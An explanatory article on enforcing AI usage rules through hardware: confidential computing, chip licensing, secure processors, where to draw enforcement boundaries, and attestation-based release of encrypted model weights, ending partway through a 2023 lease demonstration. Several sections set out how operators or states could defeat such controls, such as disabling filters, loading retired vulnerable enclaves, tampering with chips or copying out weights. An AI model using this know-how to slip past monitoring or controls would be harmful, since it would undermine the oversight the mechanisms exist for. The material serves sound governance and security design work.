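# Enforcing AI usage rules in hardware: confidential computing, licensing and secure processors

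## What a usage rule is and what hardware runs a model

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of AI chips, or of the equipment around them, that help verify or enforce rules about how people use those chips. The rules can come from a law, a treaty, an export license or a contract. For example, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that some customers have breached Nvidia's terms of service by buying its gaming chips in bulk and wiring them together to train AI models. The researchers favor putting rules in hardware because advanced chips are physical objects that come from very few firms, while anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world.

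Three mechanisms are relevant to running finished models. Confidential computing keeps a program and its data inside an isolated part of a processor, where the machine's operator cannot read or alter them. Licensing makes a chip stop working unless it holds a current, signed permission. A secure processor is a small, separately protected processor that checks and controls the use of the AI chips behind it.

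### Where the proposals came from

Most of these ideas took their present form in 2024. In January, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, which introduced the concept of "on-chip governance". The three were most immediately concerned about the smuggling of export-controlled chips. They pointed out that much of the technology already exists, since iPhones block unauthorized applications and Google checks remotely whether anyone has compromised the chips in its data centers. It needs hardening, because chip firms do not usually design such features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. They estimated that the leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to do this.

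In the same month, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, published a working paper on hardware features that might justify exempting a chip from export controls. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites one of their observations: Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip, already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic over its links, and a designer could add logic that takes a maximum value for each from a license. In April, James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) set out a licensing scheme that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to firmware, the low-level code inside a device. In August, a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), proposed the secure processor and an "interlock", which requires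 instructions to pass through the secure processor before they reach the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) credits the original concept to David Dalrymple and develops it at much greater length.

This early work mainly targeted training. The flexHEG memo lists seven regulatory uses for the hardware, and five of them concern training runs or training data. Only the last, encrypting a model so that it works only on approved devices, concerns running a finished model. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compares two government rules that also focus on training. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, and the American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>. Neither imposes any duty on computing done after training.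 Yet a developer can get more out of a trained model by letting it reason longer or by sampling many answers. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measured result, that a capability which would otherwise need 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training might then need only 10<sup>24</sup>.

### From prompt to answer

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them using an enormous amount of text until the model performs well. Running the trained model is called inference, in which a computer combines the fixed weights with a user's input to produce an output.

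AI models typically run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic these models require. Common examples are data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs. A large model usually needs more than one accelerator. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token (a word or a piece of a word). At one byte per weight, the weights take up 671 gigabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the computing part of the chip, so the weights alone would fill more than eight H100s. Newer accelerators hold more, but operators still spread large models over several, partly for memory and partly for speed.

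The usual way to spread a model is to cut up its matrices. Most of the work in each layer of the model is a multiplication *y = xW*, in which *x* is a row of numbers that represents the text so far and *W* is a large table of weights. An operator can cut *W* into horizontal strips *W*<sub>1</sub>, …, *W*<sub>n</sub>, cut *x* to match, and give one strip to each accelerator. Each then computes its own product *x*<sub>i</sub>*W*<sub>i</sub>, and the accelerators add their results together:

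*y* = *x*<sub>1</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>2</sub> + … + *x*<sub>n</sub>*W*<sub>n</sub>

No accelerator has the answer until all of them have exchanged their partial sums, and this happens in layer after layer for every token. Operators can also place whole layers on different accelerators, or, in a model like DeepSeek's that sends each token to only a few specialized sub-networks, place different sub-networks on different accelerators. All these schemes need very fast links. A group of accelerators that such links join, and that together run one copy of a model, is a pod. (The software system Kubernetes uses the same word for something unrelated.)

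*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the layout of Nvidia's NVL72, a pod of 72 GPUs in a rack or two. Each tray carries four GPUs and two host CPUs, the ordinary processors that run the operating system and hand work to the GPUs. Nvidia's own links, called NVLink, connect every GPU in the rack to every other through dedicated switches. Network cards connect the rack to a back-end network that carries data between racks. A separate front-end network leads to storage and the internet, and a third network lets staff monitor and manage the machines.

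Suppose someone sends a question to a model on such a rack. The operator has already copied the weights from storage, over the front-end network and through the host CPUs, into the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory. The question arrives over the front-end network and passes through a network card to a host CPU. Software there typically checks the user's account, may filter the text, and converts the text into tokens. The accelerators then process all the question's tokens together, layer by layer, exchanging partial sums over the links and storing intermediate results in their memory for later use. After the last layer, they have a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the accelerators run through the layers again to produce the next. The host CPU turns the tokens back into text, either as the answer grows or once it is complete,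 may filter that text too, and sends it back by the same route. The back-end network is used only if the service spreads the work over more than one rack.

Very little data needs to cross the edge of the pod to serve a customer. An answer of three thousand tokens is a file of ten or twenty kilobytes, while the weights fill hundreds of gigabytes and the traffic between accelerators is heavier still. Each accelerator in the pod holds a slice of the weights and fragments of intermediate results, which is one reason it is awkward to enforce a rule about the whole model on a single chip. The filters often run on the host CPU or on other machines, and the counters inside an accelerator don't record whether they ran.

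### Kinds of usage rule

A usage rule is a condition on how someone may run a model, and the conditions in the literature fall into roughly five kinds.

The simplest usage rule specifies which model weights a chip may run. Authorities might sign particular models as safe, and a chip without a fuller license would run only those. Petrie and colleagues outline this arrangement and warn about a version in which nobody can withdraw an approval, because people may discover how dangerous a model is long after its release.

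A rule can also require that a model run only with a given safety filter, which Petrie and colleagues call "controlled deployment". In their most ambitious example, a developer lets another country run its model privately on that country's own machines, while the hardware keeps the misuse safeguards in place and prevents anyone from extracting the weights. The host country gets access that the developer cannot cut off, and the developer gets some confidence that the model will not spread.

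Other rules restrict users or places. An exporter might sell chips that stop working outside a permitted country. To check where it is, the chip exchanges messages with a trusted landmark, which is a computer at a known location. The delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them because no signal travels faster than light. This method can typically identify the country a chip is in, but not a more precise location. Rules about users require a different check, such as an authenticated connection between a named customer and the model.

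Other rules limit volume. A license might cover a fixed number of operations, tokens or hours, after which the operator has to ask for more. Ansari describes one of Petrie's designs, which spreads small security circuits across a chip, with a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes.

The fifth kind permits inference but not training. It has commercial appeal because most buyers of inference hardware never need to train anything. Petrie and colleagues imagine a market in which these buyers run popular, pre-approved models without a license, and only those who want to develop models apply for one. But training and inference consist largely of the same multiplications, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as whether the weights change.

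Many rules that a government might want, such as "no use by criminals" and "no military use", are missing from this list because they refer to things that leave no trace in the hardware. A chip does the same arithmetic whether it drafts an email for a fraudster or a bank. Petrie and colleagues concede that malicious intent is not a technical property and that their devices could not establish who really benefits from a computation. Enforcing such a rule requires a proxy, such as the customer, the country or a filter. The proxy may be a poor one, and better hardware will not improve it.

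### Verification and enforcement

Verification shows whether an operator has followed a rule, while enforcement prevents use that would break it. For example, a rule might require a model to run with a certain filter. Under verification, the operator's hardware would produce a signed record that the filter was active, and a regulator who found gaps could fine the operator. Under enforcement, the model would not run without the filter.

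Petrie and colleagues describe the trade-offs between enforcement and verification. Enforcement prevents violations directly and does not depend on anyone's ability to catch and punish the violator, which matters when the violator is a terrorist group or a powerful state. It is also harder to build, and it gives whoever sets the rules a far-reaching and easy-to-use power over other people's machines. Verification leaves the operator free to break the rule and face the consequences. The same paper proposes binding commitments as a middle option, in which an operator locks its own machines into a rule for a fixed period, cannot undo this, and can prove to others that it has done so. Licensing can also combine enforcement and verification if the issuer renews a license only after seeing evidence of compliance.

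Ansari's taxonomies add monitoring as a separate function. Monitoring collects signals such as power draw or billing records, which show roughly what a data center is doing but don't prove any particular claim about it.

None of this applies to chips that nobody knows about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the technical side of an international agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go into monitored facilities, and finding chips that are already hidden. Usage rules in hardware belong to the first task. Koopmanschap and Barten think this task is solvable, if only because inspectors can cut the power to a building they control. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as dangerous models come to need less hardware. Of the eight proposed agreements they compared, seven include on-site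 inspectors, four include on-chip verification mechanisms, and three include licensing through firmware. So even among people who want strict controls, few expect hardware to enforce the rules by itself.

### The cryptographic terms

All three mechanisms use the same small set of tools. One is the hash, a short number that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any length. Changing a single weight in a model changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A regulator can therefore identify an approved 671-gigabyte model by its 32-byte hash.

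Public and private keys come in mathematically linked pairs. The owner publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The holder can also use the private key to compute a digital signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder signed exactly that message.

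With secure boot, a machine that is starting up runs each piece of firmware only if it carries a valid signature, normally the manufacturer's. Petrie and Aarne pair secure boot with rollback protection, which compares version numbers so that an operator cannot reinstall an old version of the firmware with a known flaw. The root of trust is the component that makes the first check, and nothing earlier in the sequence can check it. It is usually a small circuit with code and keys that the manufacturer fixes at the factory.

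Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware listing the firmware and software it has loaded. The chip hashes this code and signs the hashes with a private key that should never leave the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. A remote party can then compare the hashes with an approved list and, for instance, release a decryption key only if they match.

An attestation identifies the software but does not show that the software is free of errors. It is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* names hardware auditability as the biggest problem with the approach, because a country that distrusts a chip's maker has no good way to confirm that the chip's circuits match the design.

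### Three adversaries

In computer security, an adversary is anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, which may include an otherwise respectable company. With usage rules, unusually, the adversary often owns the machine, keeps it in a locked building and has years to work on it. How much protection a rule needs depends on what kind of owner its designers want to guard against.

A commercial operator cutting corners might switch off a filter because it slows the service, or run an undeclared model. Petrie and Aarne expect such a company to tell only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. It would look for firmware flaws that allow an innocent explanation, or tamper with a small number of devices that it could later report as lost. As a precedent, they cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests.

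A covert, well-funded group, such as a secret state program, has far more to work with: perhaps hundreds of specialists, laboratory equipment for opening chips, and possibly a hand in the design of the security hardware itself, where it could plant a subtle weakness. But it has to stay hidden, and so does the company. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, borrows a condition for this case from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. If *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the gain from cheating, then cheating does not pay when

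*p* × *C* > *G*

The protection can therefore be imperfect, as long as it leaves enough evidence, someone inspects it, and the penalty is severe.

The condition does not help against a state that openly seizes the machines. Such a state has already accepted being seen, so a higher chance of detection will not deter it. It can put thousands of experts on the problem, and if they find a flaw in the software, they may be able to use it on every chip in the country. Only hardware that erases its keys or disables itself offers much protection against this adversary, and only if it reacts before the attackers get through.

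The number of chips an attacker must defeat also varies with the rule. Petrie and Aarne observe that one compromised device may be enough to steal a model's weights, while getting around a licensing scheme might require modifying thousands or millions of devices. So a physical attack that takes a skilled team a week per chip would defeat a rule that depends on keeping the weights secret, but would have little effect on a rule on total volume.

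Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference against adversaries of differing strength. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already have in production. He rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the machines itself. The ratings are largely one person's judgment. A second rater checked the readiness scores of seven mechanisms and agreed on five. But hardly anyone in this literature is more optimistic about using today's hardware against an openly hostile state.

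## Why one chip is a hard place to enforce a rule

A usage rule can be enforced in hardware inside each accelerator, elsewhere in the server, or around a whole rack, or pod. For rules about inference, there is a good case for the pod, although the chip is the more obvious choice because governments already control exports chip by chip. A monitor inside one accelerator has access to little beyond arithmetic on a slice of a model. It would also have to keep up with terabytes of traffic a second, whereas the amount of text leaving a pod is tiny. Only the manufacturer can change the chip, and doing so takes years. These claims mostly hold, but each has exceptions, and for some rules the chip is still the better place.

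### What a monitor inside a chip can tell

Petrie and Aarne point out that when an operator splits a large model across a pod, each accelerator, viewed on its own, may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications. The numbers it multiplies aren't labeled with the question, the customer or the purpose. With a model like DeepSeek's, an accelerator that holds a few of the specialized sub-networks has even less information, because it receives only the tokens that the model sends there. Neighboring words of the same answer can therefore end up on different chips.

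The prompt usually reaches the accelerators as token numbers sent by the host CPU, and anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn those numbers back into text. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains between 10 and 40 small general-purpose processors, some of which manage the GPU and have access to everything in it, including the memory controllers. Firmware on those processors could search for the prompt, but the operator's software controls where everything is stored in memory. An operator who wanted to hide the prompt could also scramble the token numbers, or convert them to vectors on the host CPU so that they never reach the accelerator.

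Newer chips also weaken the claim that each chip holds only a slice of a model. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with the H100's 80. At one byte per weight, a model with 200 billion weights fits on a single Rubin GPU. A monitor in that chip could hash the whole model and compare the result with an approved hash. It would still have no evidence of who the customer was or whether a filter had run on the host.

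How much this matters depends on the rule. A chip can enforce a limit on its own operations, and the delay test for location works on a single chip. A limit on the total computation for one model is harder to enforce, because it requires knowing which chips worked on the model together, and that takes information about the traffic between them. A list of approved weights is also hard to enforce. Each chip could hash its own slice of the model, but the operator can divide the same model in many ways, and the list would need a hash for every slice in every layout. Rules about customers and filters are the hardest to enforce on one chip, because the relevant facts are usually on other machines.

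A mechanism in the chip can still slow work down without any information about its content. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, using a model of the A100, an older Nvidia data-center GPU. They distinguish two phases of inference: prefill, which reads the whole prompt at once, and decode, which writes the answer one token at a time. Prefill keeps reusing data in the L2 cache, a fast store that the whole chip shares, so cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced prefill speed by up to 80% while decode barely changed. Decode has little computation to do while it waits for data, so making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced decode speed by 80% while prefill barely changed.

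Ma and colleagues estimate that these controls need fewer than about 10,000 extra flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each), a negligible addition to a GPU. Performance settles at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a second. A chip could therefore slow the writing of answers and barely affect the reading of prompts, which is finer control than a kill switch offers. Ma and colleagues leave to others the problem of how to generate the signal to slow down, but they suggest two possible sources. One is a classifier on the chip, which would depend on progress in understanding what happens inside models. The other is a cryptographically signed order from a trusted authority, which would mean that someone outside the chip had already judged the use.

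### Terabytes inside, kilobytes outside

An inspection circuit close to the computing part of a chip has to handle the chip's data rates without delaying the work. According to Petrie and Aarne, an H100 moves about 3 terabytes a second between the chip and its high-bandwidth memory, and can pass 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink to other GPUs and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, the standard connection that leads toward the wider network. Nvidia's figures for the Rubin GPU are 22 terabytes a second for memory and 3.6 terabytes a second for NVLink.

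Merely encrypting the traffic gives a sense of the cost. Petrie and Aarne assume 75 operations per byte, and an H100 that can do 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second. Encrypting everything on NVLink would then take

(900 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 75) / (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power, or an equivalent amount of power and board space in a separate circuit. The same sum gives about 11% for the memory traffic and 0.5% for PCIe. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits could do better. But encryption applies the same fixed steps to every byte whatever it means, and a check that had to work out what the bytes meant would cost far more.

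A monitor could check less of the traffic. It could inspect only the PCIe link, though it would then miss whatever arrived over NVLink from another chip. It could also check random samples, as Petrie and Aarne propose for authenticating traffic when a full check would take too many resources. Sampling is good for catching an operator who repeatedly breaks a rule, but much less useful for stopping one forbidden answer.

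At the edge of a pod the quantities are very different. Suppose a pod has 72 accelerators, each with the H100's link speed:

72 × 900 GB/s ≈ 65 TB/s

Suppose also that it writes 50,000 tokens a second for all its customers together, at four bytes of text per token:

50,000 × 4 bytes/s = 200 kB/s

The links inside can carry over 300 million times as much data as the text that leaves.

This calculation is only an illustration. The racks of 72 GPUs that Nvidia sells contain later chips with faster links. The 900 gigabytes is a peak rate that covers both directions, so the sum counts each byte twice, when it leaves one chip and when it reaches another. Real pods may write more or less than 50,000 tokens a second. But if the internal traffic were half as large and the text a hundred times as large, the ratio would still be more than a million to one. Even if the pod read twenty tokens for each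 one it wrote, the prompts would add only four megabytes a second.

Data moves even faster inside newer racks. Nvidia puts the total bandwidth inside its Vera Rubin NVL72, the current rack of 72 GPUs, at 260 terabytes a second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* attributes the demand to the spread of models with specialized sub-networks, which have to exchange huge amounts of data when they are on different chips, even though the customer's text is no longer than before.

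A pod needs to exchange little data with the outside, but its network connections can carry far more. Nvidia's rack has network cards that can move 1.6 terabits (200 gigabytes) a second for each GPU. Through one GPU's share of that capacity, a thief could copy out DeepSeek V3's 671 gigabytes of weights in under four seconds. At 200 kilobytes a second, the same theft would take 39 days, even if nothing else used the connection. The text is small enough for a rule-setter to inspect, and a cap on the data rate protects the weights, but both measures work only if some device at the edge of the pod controls the traffic.

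The comparison does not hold in several cases, such as video. A compressed high-definition stream typically takes several megabits a second, more than all the text in the example, and a filter has far more work to do on each second of it. The traffic is still small next to what passes between the chips, but the computation needed to check it may not be small.

Models that spread over several pods are harder to handle, because partial results have to cross a pod's edge. Nvidia already markets its rack alongside racks of a different inference chip, the Groq 3 LPX, for models with trillions of weights and prompts of up to a million tokens. Some operators also split inference between pods, so that one processes prompts and another generates answers. The first pod then has to send the second its stored intermediate results for the whole prompt. In a large model these can take up tens or hundreds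 of kilobytes per token, compared with four bytes of text, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens becomes gigabytes of data that nobody can read as language. A rule-setter would have to draw the boundary around all the pods involved, or have secure processors at their edges recognize one another and encrypt the traffic between them.

### The wait for new chips

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in mechanisms would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others in frontier AI development. The clock starts when a manufacturer begins active work. The estimate is the sum of two parts:

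| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the mechanism to all leading accelerator designs | 1 year | 4 years |
| New accelerators replacing the old ones at the frontier | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| Total | 3.7 years | 7.9 years |

A manufacturer that began in October 2026 would therefore reach large-scale deployment between mid-2030 and autumn 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted it by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies plan to build by 2030. Even if Nvidia had started in April 2025, when their paper came out, the earliest date would have been around the end of 2028.

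The design time is a rough guess, as they admit, because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules. They cite sources that put a major architecture change at three years from design to rollout. A small addition might be quicker. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that adding a security block would be standard procedure, since chip designers routinely include circuit blocks from other firms. But he expects that it would take the designers substantial work and could complicate the chip's physical layout.

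The replacement part has better evidence. Petrie and Aarne took it from an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, so each generation soon became a small part of the total. Older generations tended to fall below half of it about four years after their introduction. The A100's generation, Ampere, first appears in the data in the second quarter of 2020 and fell below half in the first quarter of 2024. If growth slows, replacement will take longer.

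More recent figures show that chip sales can turn over quickly, while the installed stock changes more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, has largely displaced the H100 and H200 in Nvidia's sales, and one Blackwell chip, the B300, accounts for most of the computing capacity sold. The H100's share of revenue had fallen below a tenth by January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). But old chips keep running after people stop buying them. Nvidia had shipped 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, according to a company disclosure that Epoch AI uses to check its estimates. If Nvidia had built a mechanism into Blackwell from the start, most of the computing power it was selling by then would have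 had it, but four million recent GPUs would still have lacked it.

For usage rules, 2.7 to 3.9 years is probably too short, because the figure concerns the development of leading models, which quickly outgrows old chips. Running a finished model is less demanding, so a chip too slow to help train new models can still run existing ones for years. At the end of 2024, more than four years after its introduction, the Ampere generation still supplied 21% of the computing power in Epoch AI's data. A rule on inference that only new chips could enforce would not cover any of those older chips.

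Ansari's second estimate adds four years for the chips to spread widely to the CNAS report's 18 months to four years of development, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Onni Aarne is an author of both papers.

There are faster options than replacing chips. A firmware update can reach chips already in use, but it still needs the manufacturer's signature and is only as secure as the hardware it runs on. Other companies can more easily change the equipment around the chip. Petrie and Aarne note that Amazon already puts its own network cards into Nvidia's racks of 72 GPUs. A mechanism could be added to such a part without waiting for Nvidia's next design. It would still take time to build and test, and there is no comparable estimate of how long.

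### The case for the chip

A mechanism inside the chip is hard to reach, and signals that never leave the silicon are much harder to read or alter than signals on a cable or circuit board. Petrie and Aarne expect that an attacker would need advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument that can cut and rewire circuits at microscopic scale. The designer also has a smaller surface to protect than on a rack, which has walls, cables and cooling pipes.

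A mechanism built into the silicon also protects the chip from the start, because every working chip leaves the factory with it. If a separate device is added later, a smuggler can divert some of the accelerators before they get one. That gap matters a good deal for export controls, where the worry is chips that go missing on the way to the customer.

A related weakness of the pod is that its owner can take it apart. A guard at the edge of a rack controls only the accelerators behind it, so an owner willing to accept slower connections between the trays can escape the rule by moving them to another building. A rule enforced inside the chip would still apply after the move.

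A chip is well suited to an on/off rule, because permission to run at all requires no knowledge of prompts or customers. Petrie's design, which scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip, takes advantage of this. An attacker usually needs to find only one weakness, but here would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the arithmetic circuits around them, and then do the same on the next chip. Petrie suggests that future versions could permit only specific model weights or approved workloads, but that would bring back the problems of slices and layouts.

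Ansari compares this scattered design with a single secure processor in a protected enclosure. The scattered circuits are harder to defeat because there are many of them, but they have no shared tamper-proof boundary. The single processor is easier to harden, but all enforcement depends on it, and Ansari finds nothing published on how much it would slow the accelerator's traffic. His lowest-rated option is to reuse the performance counters already in Nvidia's chips. The makers built these for debugging, and firmware can access them. They might be enough for domestic regulation of companies that cooperate.

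### What a pod costs

One successful attack on a pod unlocks every accelerator in it. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. To reach that number, an attacker would have to open 10,000 locks if each chip had its own, but only 139 if each lock covered a rack of 72. If each lock took a week of skilled work to open, a well-funded group with several teams could manage 139, but 10,000 would be hopeless.

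Repairs are the other problem. For security it would be best never to open an enclosure after sealing it, but accelerators fail, and the more of them there are inside, the sooner one will. If each has an independent probability *f* of failing within a year, a sealed group of *n* gets through the year intact with probability

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *f* is 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a tray of four accelerators has an 81% chance of having no failures, and a rack of 72 has a 2.5% chance. At 1%, the rack's chance is slightly below half. Spare accelerators inside the enclosure can take over for some that fail. Permanently sealing Nvidia's racks would give up much of the benefit of their modular design.

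False alarms also do more damage when the enclosure holds more chips. Some proposed enclosures permanently disable what is inside when they detect tampering. A faulty sensor on a sealed rack could therefore disable 72 accelerators, rather than the one it would disable on a single chip.

### Choosing a boundary

A rule could also be enforced at a level between the chip and the rack, or across the whole building. The table uses the layout of Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, in which each board carries two GPUs and each tray carries two boards. Its traffic figures are peak NVLink rates.

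| Boundary | Accelerators inside | NVLink traffic across it | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 3.6 TB/s | Small surface; protection from the factory onward; suits on/off rules | Needs the chip's maker; usually holds only part of a large model |
| Board | 2 | 7.2 TB/s | Room for a separate security chip; the host CPU is inside | Tied to one board design; large models still extend beyond it |
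| Tray | 4 | 14.4 TB/s | Few accelerators lost if one fails; staff can replace it whole | Heavy traffic still crosses the boundary |
| Rack | 72 | None; up to 260 TB/s stays inside | Can hold a whole model, so that mostly text crosses the edge | One breach frees 72 accelerators; hard to repair when sealed |
| Data center | Thousands | None | Covers models that span racks; can use existing guards and cameras | Staff and spare parts come and go; a very large area to watch |

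The board and the tray are awkward compromises for inference. They are larger than a chip and so harder to protect, yet a big model's internal traffic still crosses their boundaries. They make more sense for a model small enough to fit inside. The data center is the quickest boundary to set up, and Petrie and Aarne mention it as the extreme case of an enclosure, but its security depends mostly on people and procedures.

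Designers can also combine boundaries. Petrie and Aarne favor a larger enclosure around a protected chip because an attacker would find it harder to get tools into position. Combining boundaries could also help enforce usage rules. If a chip ran only while it could authenticate the secure processor at the edge of its own pod, it would be useless to an owner who took the pod apart. The content check would stay at the edge, where the text is, so the chip would need only an on/off switch. Adding that switch would again require the manufacturer's help, and it would take several years unless firmware were secure enough to provide it.

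## Confidential computing and the release of model keys

Some accelerators on sale today can help enforce a usage rule because they contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), the isolated part of a processor on which confidential computing relies. A model's owner can use the TEE to set conditions on how others run the model, by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to hardware that has loaded approved software. If the operator removes the safety filter from that software, the weights stay encrypted and the model does not run.

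*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, describes a design of this kind. It involves three parties who do not trust one another: the model's owner, the user who sends prompts, and the service provider who runs the machines. The design aims to keep the weights and prompts secret. But if only approved software can obtain the key, whoever approves the software also decides how the model runs, and can use that power to enforce usage rules.

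### From encrypted weights to a running model

The owner encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts that key with a second. The second key stays in a key service, a separately protected system that decrypts data for authorized callers without ever releasing that key. The encrypted weights can be kept in ordinary cloud storage, because a thief who copies them cannot read them.

When the operator starts the machine, a process known as measured boot records what it loads. Each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it and adds the result to a register in the security hardware. No software can set this register to a value of its choice. It can only replace the old value *R* with a new one that depends on the old:

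*R*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*R*<sub>old</sub> ∥ *m*)

Here *m* is the hash of the next piece of software, *H* is the hash function, and ∥ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every piece and on their order, so a tampered driver cannot later erase the evidence that it was loaded. Secure boot blocks unsigned software, whereas measured boot only records what was loaded and leaves the judgment to whoever reads the record.

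The CPU and the accelerators then attest to what they have loaded. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each Blackwell GPU signs its report with a private key that Nvidia fuses into the silicon at the factory. The machine sends this report to the key service, along with measurements from the CPU's TEE. The program inside the TEE also creates a new key pair and includes the public key in the attestation.

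The key service compares the measurements with an approved list. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that divides this work among several programs. A key broker receives the request and forwards the evidence to an attestation service, which looks up the known good measurements. For specialized hardware, the attestation service can pass the evidence on to a service that Nvidia or Intel runs. If the measurements match, the broker issues a token, which the isolated program exchanges for the key. A model owner who uses the chipmaker's service therefore relies on the chipmaker for both the hardware and its verification. Deciding which software belongs on the approved list is a separate problem.

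The service releases the key by encrypting it with the new public key from the attestation. The operator's software passes the encrypted key to the TEE but cannot decrypt it, because the matching private key never leaves the TEE. The isolated program then decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering prompts.

### Putting the rule into the software

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the isolated program is a generic loader that contains no secrets and can run many different models. To enforce a usage rule, it would also have to contain the filter, the logging code and the code that applies any limits, and the measurement would have to cover all of them. If the filter is a model, its weights need a hash too, or the operator could swap in a filter that approves everything. Settings, such as the score at which the filter blocks an answer, need the same protection. A filter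 on another machine helps only if that machine attests as well.

The measurements only identify a program, so someone has to read the source code and confirm that the program enforces the rule. That person also needs to know that the compiled program matches the source, since whoever compiles it could add code that the source doesn't contain. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the same source separately and compare the results byte for byte. They also recommend leaving out any library the program doesn't need, since a flaw in a library could expose the weights.

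Even then, the operator controls the power and the network. Nvidia lists threats its design does not protect against, including bugs in the application, an operator who refuses to run the work or cuts it off, and anything that happens on the outside network. Switching the model off breaks no usage rule, but an operator might let prompts in and answers out while discarding the log records sent to a regulator. To prevent this, the program would have to stop answering whenever it did not receive a signed acknowledgment of its records.

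Limits on volume have a similar problem. Some current TEEs have no persistent storage, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note in another context, so a counter inside one would reset to zero at every restart. Either a party outside the TEE has to keep the count, or the key service has to limit how often it releases the key.

### When the software changes or the owner withdraws the key

If the operator changes one line of the filter, its hash changes, and the key service withholds the key the next time the machine starts. A legitimate security patch has the same effect, so every update needs approval before the operator installs it. The service also has to accept both the old and new versions while the operator updates the machines.

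The old version must then come off the list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks ("enclave" is another word for the isolated program and its TEE), in which the attacker loads a retired version with a known flaw. If the service still accepts that version, it releases the key, and the attacker uses the flaw to get at the weights. The list must also exclude any program running in debug mode, which lets an operator watch what the program does.

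Withdrawing permission to use a key prevents machines from starting the model, but usually does not stop those already running it. According to Nvidia, attestation typically happens once, at startup. After that, the decrypted weights are in protected memory and the program needs nothing more from the key service, so it can continue until someone restarts the machine. For the owner to stop it sooner, the approved software has to request new permission at intervals and erase the weights if none arrives.

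Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service for especially risky models offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. This gives a thief fewer chances to obtain the key, but it too has no effect on a model that is already running. The owner also can't recall existing encrypted copies, which an attacker can store for years in the hope of stealing the key later or breaking the encryption.

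### A demonstration with a quota and an off-switch

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and Mithril Security, a startup, built a small system that continued to require permission after the model had started. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes the scenario as a lease. A "custodian" owns a valuable model, and a "borrower" wants to run it on its own premises but should never have direct access to the weights.

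The custodian ships the borrower a server without the model on it. The server has an Intel processor that supports SGX, Intel's technology for isolating a program on a CPU. When the server starts, the isolated program sends an attestation to the custodian's server. The custodian uses it to check that the hardware is genuine and that the program contains the right restrictions. The two sides then agree on an encryption key, and the custodian sends the model over the encrypted connection.

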